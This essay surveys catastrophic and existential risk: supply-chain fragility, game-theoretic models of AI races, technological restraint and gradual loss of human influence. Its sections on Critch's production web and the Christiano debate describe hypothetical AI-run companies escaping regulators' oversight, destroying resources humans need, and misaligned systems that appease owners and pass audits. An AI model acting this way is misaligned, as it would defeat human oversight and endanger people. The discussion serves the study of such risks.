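Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't predict which technology will be the black ball or when someone will draw it. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A separate, much stronger version of the hypothesis concerns existential catastrophe. He argues that extremely effective surveillance and strong global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world, but he doesn't say whether they would be worth their dangers.

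It is hard to say what evidence would refute the hypothesis. Humanity's long history of surviving its inventions is some evidence against it, but for most of that history nobody could have used any invention to kill a billion people, so we can infer little from it about future inventions.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is very hard to prove and that the urn is too crude a model. It makes invention look random, when each technology builds on others and people can choose which to pursue. The phrase "technological development continues" is therefore ambiguous, because development might take many directions. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would offer the kind of knowledge a mechanic has of an engine, such as which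 groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

Bostrom partly accepts this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, so researchers could slow work on the suspicious ones. A map would probably help with dangers that follow from known science. It would have helped the designers of Castle Bravo less, because they were experts on the reaction they got wrong. Publishing it would also be risky, since people who wanted a black ball could read it too.

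### How harmless inventions add up

Manheim thinks that even if the mapmakers succeeded and nobody ever drew a black ball, civilisation could still destroy itself with white and grey ones. He replaces the urn with a robot exploring unfamiliar ground for rewards. Bostrom's black ball is a trap that the robot might fall into. Manheim worries that the robot will dig in so many places that the ground eventually gives way, even if each hole was safe to dig. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

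An argument like this depends heavily on a word like "indefinitely", because even a small constant risk adds up over time. If the chance of collapse stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000, without becoming any more fragile. But if the annual chance started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total chance of collapse would never exceed about 18%. The disagreement is therefore about whether the risk falls, and how fast.

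Manheim makes three assumptions about individual systems and says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. The first is that new technology will keep making at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient but less resilient. The second is that economic growth won't make resources so plentiful that people can easily afford spares for everything. The third is that fragility is hard enough to identify that some failures will come as a surprise.

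Carmaking illustrates the trend towards efficiency. In the late 1920s, Ford's River Rouge complex turned raw materials into finished cars with its own steel mill, glass plant and power station, so a rival's bankruptcy would not have harmed it. Sheffi and Lynn (2014) recount in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* that by November 2008 Ford's chief executive was asking the US Senate to help his competitors. The American carmakers shared more than 90% of their suppliers, and he expected one competitor's collapse to disrupt Ford's factories within days, if not hours.

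Manheim himself raises the best counterexample, computer networks. Individual computers often break, but the networks that connect them are robust by design, so efficiency and resilience can improve together. He replies that engineers prepare for the faults they expect, and that designed resilience lacks the variety found in nature. In an ecosystem, several species often do the same job in different ways, while good programmers try to have one piece of code for each job. This reduces the number of bugs, but any that remain can affect everything that uses the code. Having several manufacturers doesn't always help either. The Spectre flaws affected different companies' processors because those processors all saved time by guessing which instructions would come next.

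The internet shows that technology doesn't always make systems more fragile. But Manheim's assumption requires only one critical system to become more fragile, so it is easy to satisfy and almost impossible to test.

A stronger objection to his assumption about scarce resources is that people don't need unlimited wealth to become safer. The international disaster database EM-DAT records an average of roughly half a million deaths a year from natural disasters in the 1920s and fewer than 100,000 in recent decades, although the population has quadrupled. The early records are incomplete, and a few droughts in China and the Soviet Union account for most of the deaths in the 1920s. Even so, warnings, sturdier buildings and imported food have clearly saved many lives. The trend is weaker evidence about the worst disasters, because deaths would decline in the same way in a world like the hundred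 ladders tied together, until all the ladders fell.

The assumption that fragility is hard to see has the best support. Three days after the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, General Motors had identified 390 parts that it might run short of. According to Sheffi and Lynn, its staff were still finding more 11 weeks later, when the number peaked at 5,850. The company's suppliers often kept the names of their own suppliers secret so that customers couldn't buy from those firms directly. *Unlocking Supply Chain Economic Value Through Multi-Tier Supplier Network Visibility* (2026) reports that most firms still see only the companies that supply them directly.

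### Who pays for resilience?

Even a firm that knows about a weakness may have little reason to fix it. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the firm 10 and everyone else 90, and a safeguard costing 2 would cut the chance of failure by ten percentage points. On average, the safeguard would save the firm a tenth of 10, or 1, so the firm would not spend 2 on it. But it would save society as a whole a tenth of 100, or 10, which is five times its cost.

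Manheim concludes that resilience is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay for it, so too few pay. Making the firm liable for the damage would help, but a firm can lose no more than it owns, so if it owns only 10, the other 90 goes unpaid. The people at risk could also pay for the safeguard themselves, since they stand to gain 9 from it and the firm needs only a little more than 1 to change its mind. A single large customer might well make that deal, but thousands of small ones probably wouldn't, because each would rather let the others pay and many have never heard of the firm.

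Competition corrects part of the problem. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the only American factory making Folgers coffee, its owner, Procter & Gamble, made enormous efforts to reopen it because other coffee makers were ready to take its customers. But when a failure hits every competitor, none of them loses market share. After the storm Sandy in 2012, AT&T's technology chief pointed out that all the mobile networks in Manhattan had suffered and that tests found little difference between them. Sheffi and Lynn think it can be rational for a firm to worry mainly about keeping up with its rivals. If so, firms have much less reason to guard against shared failures, which are the kind that matter here, than against their own.

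### The paint factory

Manheim's most concrete example also comes from the 2011 disaster. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. The German company Merck made the glittering pigment, called Xirallic, at Onahama, near the Fukushima nuclear power station. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) describes the factory as the only one in the world that made it. After the plant was evacuated, Chrysler and others restricted orders for cars in certain shades of black and red.

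Manheim cites Sheffi and Lynn for this story, but they tell it to make nearly the opposite point. A few customers couldn't get the colour they wanted, but the world was never short of cars. Sheffi and Lynn reserve "systemic" for a widespread and lasting shortage of something with no substitute, and they weren't sure the world had ever had one. CarAdvice's *Xirallic paint pigment back into production in Japan* reports that Merck had repaired the plant by 8 May, about two months after the earthquake. The wider disruption lasted longer. SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) reports that Toyota didn't expect its worldwide operations to return to normal before November or December.

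To show how common hidden dependence is, Manheim cites research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, and reports that between 12% and 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers, the companies that supply suppliers. *Are you Resilient?*, by two of the researchers, Li and Anupindi, maps 13,670 links among 4,538 firms in the high-tech industry. On average, 20% of a manufacturer's second-tier suppliers served at least two of its direct suppliers, and 2.3% served at least five. Twenty of Dell's direct suppliers and 21 of Sony's bought from a single semiconductor company, STATS ChipPAC.

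This sharing measurably affects investors. *When Ignorance Is Not Bliss*, in the version published in 2021, examines manufacturers' share prices after something went wrong at a second-tier supplier. The shares did worse than expected, and the losses were larger when more of the manufacturer's direct suppliers relied on the affected second-tier supplier.

So the overlap is real and costly, but the percentages don't measure how easily production would stop. That depends on whether someone else can make the missing part, and how soon. If all of a manufacturer's suppliers buy from the same five chip companies, the overlap is complete, yet the manufacturer might cope with losing any one of the five.

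### From breakdown to collapse

According to Manheim, even a large number of breakdowns like this would amount to a collapse only if three further conditions were met. People must depend on complex systems that they can't replace with simpler ones. Failures must be rare enough that, before one occurs, those systems grow far beyond what anyone could maintain or replace. And the failures must either trigger each other or share a single cause.

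People often can't return to an older system, because factories scrap their old machines, skilled workers retire, and old software won't run on new computers. But when a system fails, they seldom need to return, because they can use a substitute. In 2011 car buyers could choose another colour. In 2012 a fire in Germany stopped a plant that made almost half the world's supply of a chemical needed for the nylon in cars' fuel and brake lines, and engineers approved alternatives quickly enough to keep the car factories running. Synthetic fertiliser, which helps to grow the food of roughly half the world's population, would be much harder to replace. The condition probably holds for a small number of systems, though these include some of the most important.

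Critics can challenge the requirement that failures be rare, because people learn from failures. CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* reports that after the earthquake Merck planned a second production site for its pigment, in Germany. Many companies also strengthened their emergency teams. Manheim replies that moderate precautions could make matters worse by preventing small failures that people would have learned from, so that the system is larger and more complex when it finally fails.

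The history of Japanese carmaking supports both sides. In 1997 a fire at a valve factory stopped every Toyota plant in Japan, but other carmakers were unaffected and helped Toyota recover. Ten years later an earthquake closed a factory that made piston rings costing $1.50 each, and Toyota, Nissan, Honda and the maker of Subaru all halted production. Sheffi and Lynn explain that carmakers had by then begun buying from one another's suppliers. The industry had evidently not learned to avoid shared suppliers, although it recovered fairly quickly both times.

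Manheim's evidence is weakest on the condition that failures spread or strike together. He accepts that if large failures were independent, several of them coinciding would be "vanishingly unlikely". One of his examples of a shared dependency is Salesforce, whose customer-management software failed in 2019, briefly interrupting sales work in many industries. Taiwan's chip factories are a more serious example. Sheffi and Lynn reported in 2014 that the island had almost 70% of the world's contract chipmaking capacity, and an earthquake there in 1999 had helped push the price of computer memory up fivefold. But existing machines would keep working if the supply of new chips stopped, which would give people time to respond. Manheim argues convincingly that firms underinvest in resilience, but his evidence doesn't show that this leads inevitably to collapse.

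### Would a collapse be permanent?

Neither hypothesis, as usually stated, is about extinction. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, many times the number alive when farming began. Fragility alone would be unlikely to kill the rest. Those who depend most on fertiliser, fuel and electricity would be in the greatest danger, while some subsistence farmers and herders need little of any of them. Once the fragile systems have failed, their fragility can do no more harm. Killing the scattered survivors would take something else, such as a pathogen or a long nuclear winter. A few of Bostrom's black balls, most obviously strange matter, could cause extinction directly.

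Optimists about recovery point out that people in several parts of the world independently invented farming, and later cities and writing. Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population without ending its civilisation. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have books, scrap metal and crops improved over thousands of years. These precedents are encouraging but only loosely comparable. The plague left buildings and tools intact, and when earlier societies collapsed, societies elsewhere kept their skills. After a global collapse, survivors might have nobody to relearn from, and much practical knowledge exists only in the heads of people who use it every day.

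The most common reason for doubting that industry could return is the latent risk already mentioned, the loss of easily reached fuel. Proven coal reserves are about a trillion tonnes, enough to last more than a thousand years at the 1900 rate of mining. But those reserves are what modern machines can reach, and survivors with picks and hand pumps could reach far less. In a 2015 essay in *Aeon*, the scientist Lewis Dartnell considers whether charcoal and water power could replace coal. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal, but Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. Survivors would, however, know that generators and electric motors work, which nobody knew in 1750, and they could salvage some metal instead of smelting all of it. Depletion therefore seems more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it, though nobody can test this.

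Recovery wouldn't necessarily end the danger. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, the fighting stops once people can no longer build the bombs, but they pass the secret down the generations. When their descendants learn to make sheet glass and electricity again, the weapons return. Weapons could also outlast the factories that made them. A fragile world would at least give its survivors a chance to build differently, although the firm that declined to spend 2 on a safeguard would have the same incentive to decline again. If civilisation kept collapsing and recovering without ever escaping the cycle, that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even with millions of people still alive.

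## Competitive pressure and risks that no one chooses

A firm may skip a safeguard because other people would bear most of the loss. A firm that would gladly pay for the safeguard may also skip it, because it expects a less careful rival to take its customers. If every firm reasons this way, the industry takes a risk that none of its members wanted.

### Two firms and a shortcut

Suppose two firms are developing the same risky technology, and each can work carefully or rush. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both rush, they share the same market but an accident is more likely, so each can expect only 2. If only one rushes, it captures most of the market and earns 4, while the careful firm earns 1.

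| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Firm A does better by rushing whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or rushes (2 instead of 1). B is in the same position. So both rush and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Promising to be careful doesn't help unless someone can enforce the promise, because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

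In a multipolar trap, each of several rivals acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose ten firms can each take a shortcut that earns the firm 5 but makes a shared accident more likely, at an expected cost of 1 to each of the ten. A firm that takes the shortcut gains 4 whatever the others do. But if all ten take it, each gains 5 and loses 10. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about why systems that everyone hates can persist.

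These conclusions depend on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize, and that racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. Suppose the danger of an accident reduced the lone racer's earnings in the table from 4 to 2.5. Firm A would then prefer to be careful as long as it expected B to be careful, so the game would be an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. We therefore can't tell whether a real race is a prisoner's dilemma without some idea of the size of the prize and the risk.

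### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much risk to take. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

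Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team can gain little ground by cutting precautions.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth es to it, so the cut brings a benefit of εes/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The benefit equals the cost when

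s = µ/(en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks, and a disaster is most likely when even the best team is weak. If every team knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two. With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by dropping its own precautions.

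The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both increase the danger here, while less enmity reduces it. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. But adding teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

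Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of each effect. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so they know much more about their rivals.

### When knowing more helps

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

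e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race.

Luck also changes how information about capabilities affects safety. States compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut more corners if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about everyone's capability is safer than secrecy unless m is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Knowing no one's capability, including one's own, remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

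They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The example shows that a state may race against a rival that is barely competing. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a state can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

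*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models races between states, concludes that being behind doesn't always make a state reckless. In its model, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

In these models of information, teams choose their level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, from a complete stop to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

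If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). They can't sustain a joint slowdown when the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below this threshold. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing without limit is no longer stable when the risk is above this second threshold, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

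The low-risk case may be the most worrying for the public. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a risk that seems small to them could be unacceptable to everyone else. They would then be racing because it suited them, so helping them trust each other wouldn't stop them.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the rival's reaction is not delayed too long. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team could use information only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to make its own restraint conditional on its rival's, which is probably closer to the situation of companies that compete for years.

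Some experimental evidence suggests that people race for fear of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which raised their own risk of a setback. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the unsafe choices. Participants also responded to their opponents and to the fear of falling behind, and those who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them. Only the unsafe player bore the risk, as in an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment doesn't show whether people would gamble as readily with everyone's safety.

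### The production web

The race models give every player a fixed set of choices. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, considered what happens when the players can change. An agent-agnostic process keeps its course whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold back one person.

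Critch's main example is a story about an economy he calls the production web. Companies adopt AI software that does most of a manager's job, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another, build robotic factories and eventually need nothing from companies run by people. They give generous payments to the workers they replace and sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and plaintiffs can't easily show harm while everyone is getting richer. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

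He tells the story several times with different details. In the first version, companies automate management before engineering and abandon human-run banks for digital currencies because the banks are too slow. In the second, they automate engineering first. In the third, some banks automate and keep the business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries must follow or lose importance. The fourth begins with automated trading organisations and takes only a couple of years. In every version, people hand over more and more work, lose control and finally die out.

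Critch explains the shared ending by treating competitive pressure as a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from a course. In the production web, a company that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes, which keeps the trend towards automation going. Persuading one company to hold back wouldn't change the trend, because another would take its customers. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as well as making individual AI systems safer.

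Critch applies the same reasoning to war. In his example, two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One detector malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether a machine launches the weapons or an officer does on the machine's advice, because both follow the same policy of answering threats with threats. He accepts that better detectors would also reduce the danger.

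The stories illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it. The ending stays the same when the details change because Critch wrote it that way. The outcome depends on the strength of competition, but he varies that less than the order of events. Large companies often stay inefficient for decades, customers sometimes refuse automation, and governments break up or nationalise firms. If these factors weaken the loop enough, the process isn't robust.

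### Would AI that serves its owners prevent this?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people it works for want. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied to Critch that the production web is a story about AI systems that aren't aligned. He agreed that competition can make firms produce and invest as much as possible, but said that this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. He argued that an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders would keep paying them and, if oxygen were running out, would put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories. He asked which of this AI's decisions would lead to its shareholders' deaths.

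Critch answered that the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board to check its plans. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Critch considers each of these AIs fairly well aligned, since it followed its instructions.

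For Christiano, a central example of misalignment is an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. His disagreement with Critch is partly about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls add up over many decisions, much as a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over centuries. These shortfalls matter much less if somebody can correct the bad decisions as they occur.

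Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much keeping AI aligned would hold people back in a competitive world. Christiano thinks that people could live well on a tiny part of a fast-growing economy and invest the rest, so caring about human welfare would hardly slow them down. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of their income while the rest of the world saved 99%, their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third. Critch thinks ignoring human values would be a bigger advantage than this early on, when companies and countries are still competing for position. He thinks those that cared about people would find it easiest to keep up by copying or investing in those that didn't.

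Christiano's figures depend on people saving nearly all their income. The world currently saves about a quarter. Someone who kept saving a quarter while everyone else saved everything would be ten times richer after the 10,000-fold growth, but their share of the economy would fall to a thousandth of what it had been. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing about survival than about influence, though he did point out that taxes and war redistribute far more wealth than differences in saving do.

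Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether aligned AIs could get people out of the trap. Several asked why AI chief executives that foresaw the disaster wouldn't propose an agreement to one another. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask their AIs to design the means of cooperation. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, observed that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If honest AI advisers told the leaders of those governments that they were about to die, he expected the leaders to act, much as leaders have avoided nuclear war.

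Critch replied that simple goals are easier to agree on than complicated ones, so companies might agree to increase production long before they could agree on how to protect everything people care about. Christiano asked for an example. He saw no reason why American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would cooperate with each other better than their governments do, since a firm that gave its secrets to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch didn't provide a convincing example. But Shulman's argument is also incomplete, because it depends on governments recognising the danger while they can still act, and the process Critch describes has no obvious point at which they would become alarmed.

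The remaining question is whether owners would notice and object. In Critch's story, board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Christiano expects a properly aligned AI to explain the situation to them. He conceded, though, that many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned AI that performed well and passed its audits, so companies might not pay for anything better. Another participant suggested that much depends on how hard it is to check on an AI. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check would give up safety for a small gain in speed. If checking took nearly as much work as training the AI, the AI was probably badly misaligned already.

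Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate, thought the story would stop being plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. That seems right for the version in which everyone dies. The two men also agreed on more than their long exchange suggests. Critch wanted more new researchers to work on cooperation but didn't want Christiano to give up alignment. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct this century because competing cultures give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI or group takes over the world. These are personal estimates, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years.

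Christiano's argument is more reassuring for shareholders than for other people. An AI perfectly loyal to its owners would have no obligation to someone who owned no shares and had lost their job to it. That person would have to rely on the state, and people might be losing influence over the state too.

### Technologies that people held back

Despite competitive pressure, people have given up useful but dangerous technologies many times. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause was short, and nobody had to give up the field for good.

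Restraint over a longer period can survive an occasional breach. In 2015, scientists broadly agreed that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes before settling the questions of safety and ethics. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and there was no rush to follow him.

Firms have held back too, usually under public pressure. In 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell crops engineered to produce sterile seeds, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Clearview AI, a smaller company, kept supplying the police. The large companies' restraint reduced their own involvement more than it reduced the use of the technology, as one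 would expect in a multipolar trap.

States have given up even nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states know they are too far behind the nuclear powers to gain from a race, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers them help with peaceful nuclear technology if they stay out. *The IAEA Solution* analyses this kind of bargain, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. The researchers cite Argentina and Brazil as states that could build a bomb and choose not to. But in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and they joined the treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Civilian rule and better relations between them probably mattered more than the treaty's rewards.

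South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the threats it had built them against were receding. The secrecy may have helped prevent an arms race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Even so, the Americans didn't resume their programme. They already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them.

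The atomic bomb is the best-known case of people continuing to develop a dangerous technology after the race that prompted it had ended. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When evidence arrived in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. The war with Japan gave the project's leaders another reason to continue, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act on the possibility of a bomb, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

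These cases show that races aren't inevitable, but most of the people who held back gave up fairly little. The Americans had another deterrent, IBM had other products, and Berg's colleagues could resume most of their work within months. A company that stopped developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would give up its main business. Governments want the same models for their economies and armed forces, and have no obvious substitute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

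It is also harder to say what an AI company should refrain from doing. People can ban a particular thing, such as a sterile seed or an atomic bomb, but a more capable model may help a doctor and a weapons designer equally well. Experts also disagree about how dangerous the next model will be. Rivals can't easily check what a company has built until it releases a product, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this delay makes restraint unstable. Racing encourages secrecy, which makes checking even harder.

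Some features of frontier AI make restraint easier. Only a few companies are near the frontier, and they need large data centres and specialised chips that are difficult to hide. Gene editing needs much less equipment, yet scientists have mostly respected the limits placed on it. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, whereas few people building nuclear weapons called for restraint while they were still working on them. But the AI companies have no joint agency to inspect one another's work, like the one Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 for their nuclear programmes.

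## Accumulating harms and the gradual loss of human influence

A race to build powerful AI could end in one enormous accident, but most of the harm that people blame on AI today is far smaller, such as a faked video, a lost job or an intrusive camera. Researchers usually treat these smaller harms as an ethical issue, separate from existential risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues against this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) because smaller harms can build on one another.

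In the more familiar kind of catastrophe, which she calls decisive, a single event kills everyone or does damage from which humanity never recovers. The standard example is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society until a modest shock can break it. The harms come from many ordinary AI systems, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone. In the picture of the ball in the valley, a decisive catastrophe is a huge push, while accumulating harms make the valley shallower until a small push can send the ball out.

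### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked enough household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. AI systems routinely invade people's privacy and profile them unfairly.

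A healthy society has some defence against each of these harms, but in the scenario the other harms have weakened that defence. Voters could demand help for people who lose their jobs, but they can no longer agree on basic facts, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income. Critics could expose abuses of surveillance, but people censor themselves when they think they are being watched. When citizens resist, governments watch them more closely. The two blocs could defend their power grids together, but they are fighting an economic war.

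The final crisis starts with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose small errors had seemed harmless, fail under the strain. Governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

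The story is a useful account of how safeguards can fail together, but its trigger is not modest. An attack that cut power on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A better test of the accumulative hypothesis would compare the effects of the same attack on a strong society and a weakened one. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against historical data.

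She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Connection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential.

### When institutions no longer need people

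Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in darkness and war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which the lights stay on and the economy may even boom. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, run offices and produce ideas.
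2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use the substitute, and those that refuse will lose ground.
4. When people lose influence in one of the three domains, their position in the other two gets weaker.
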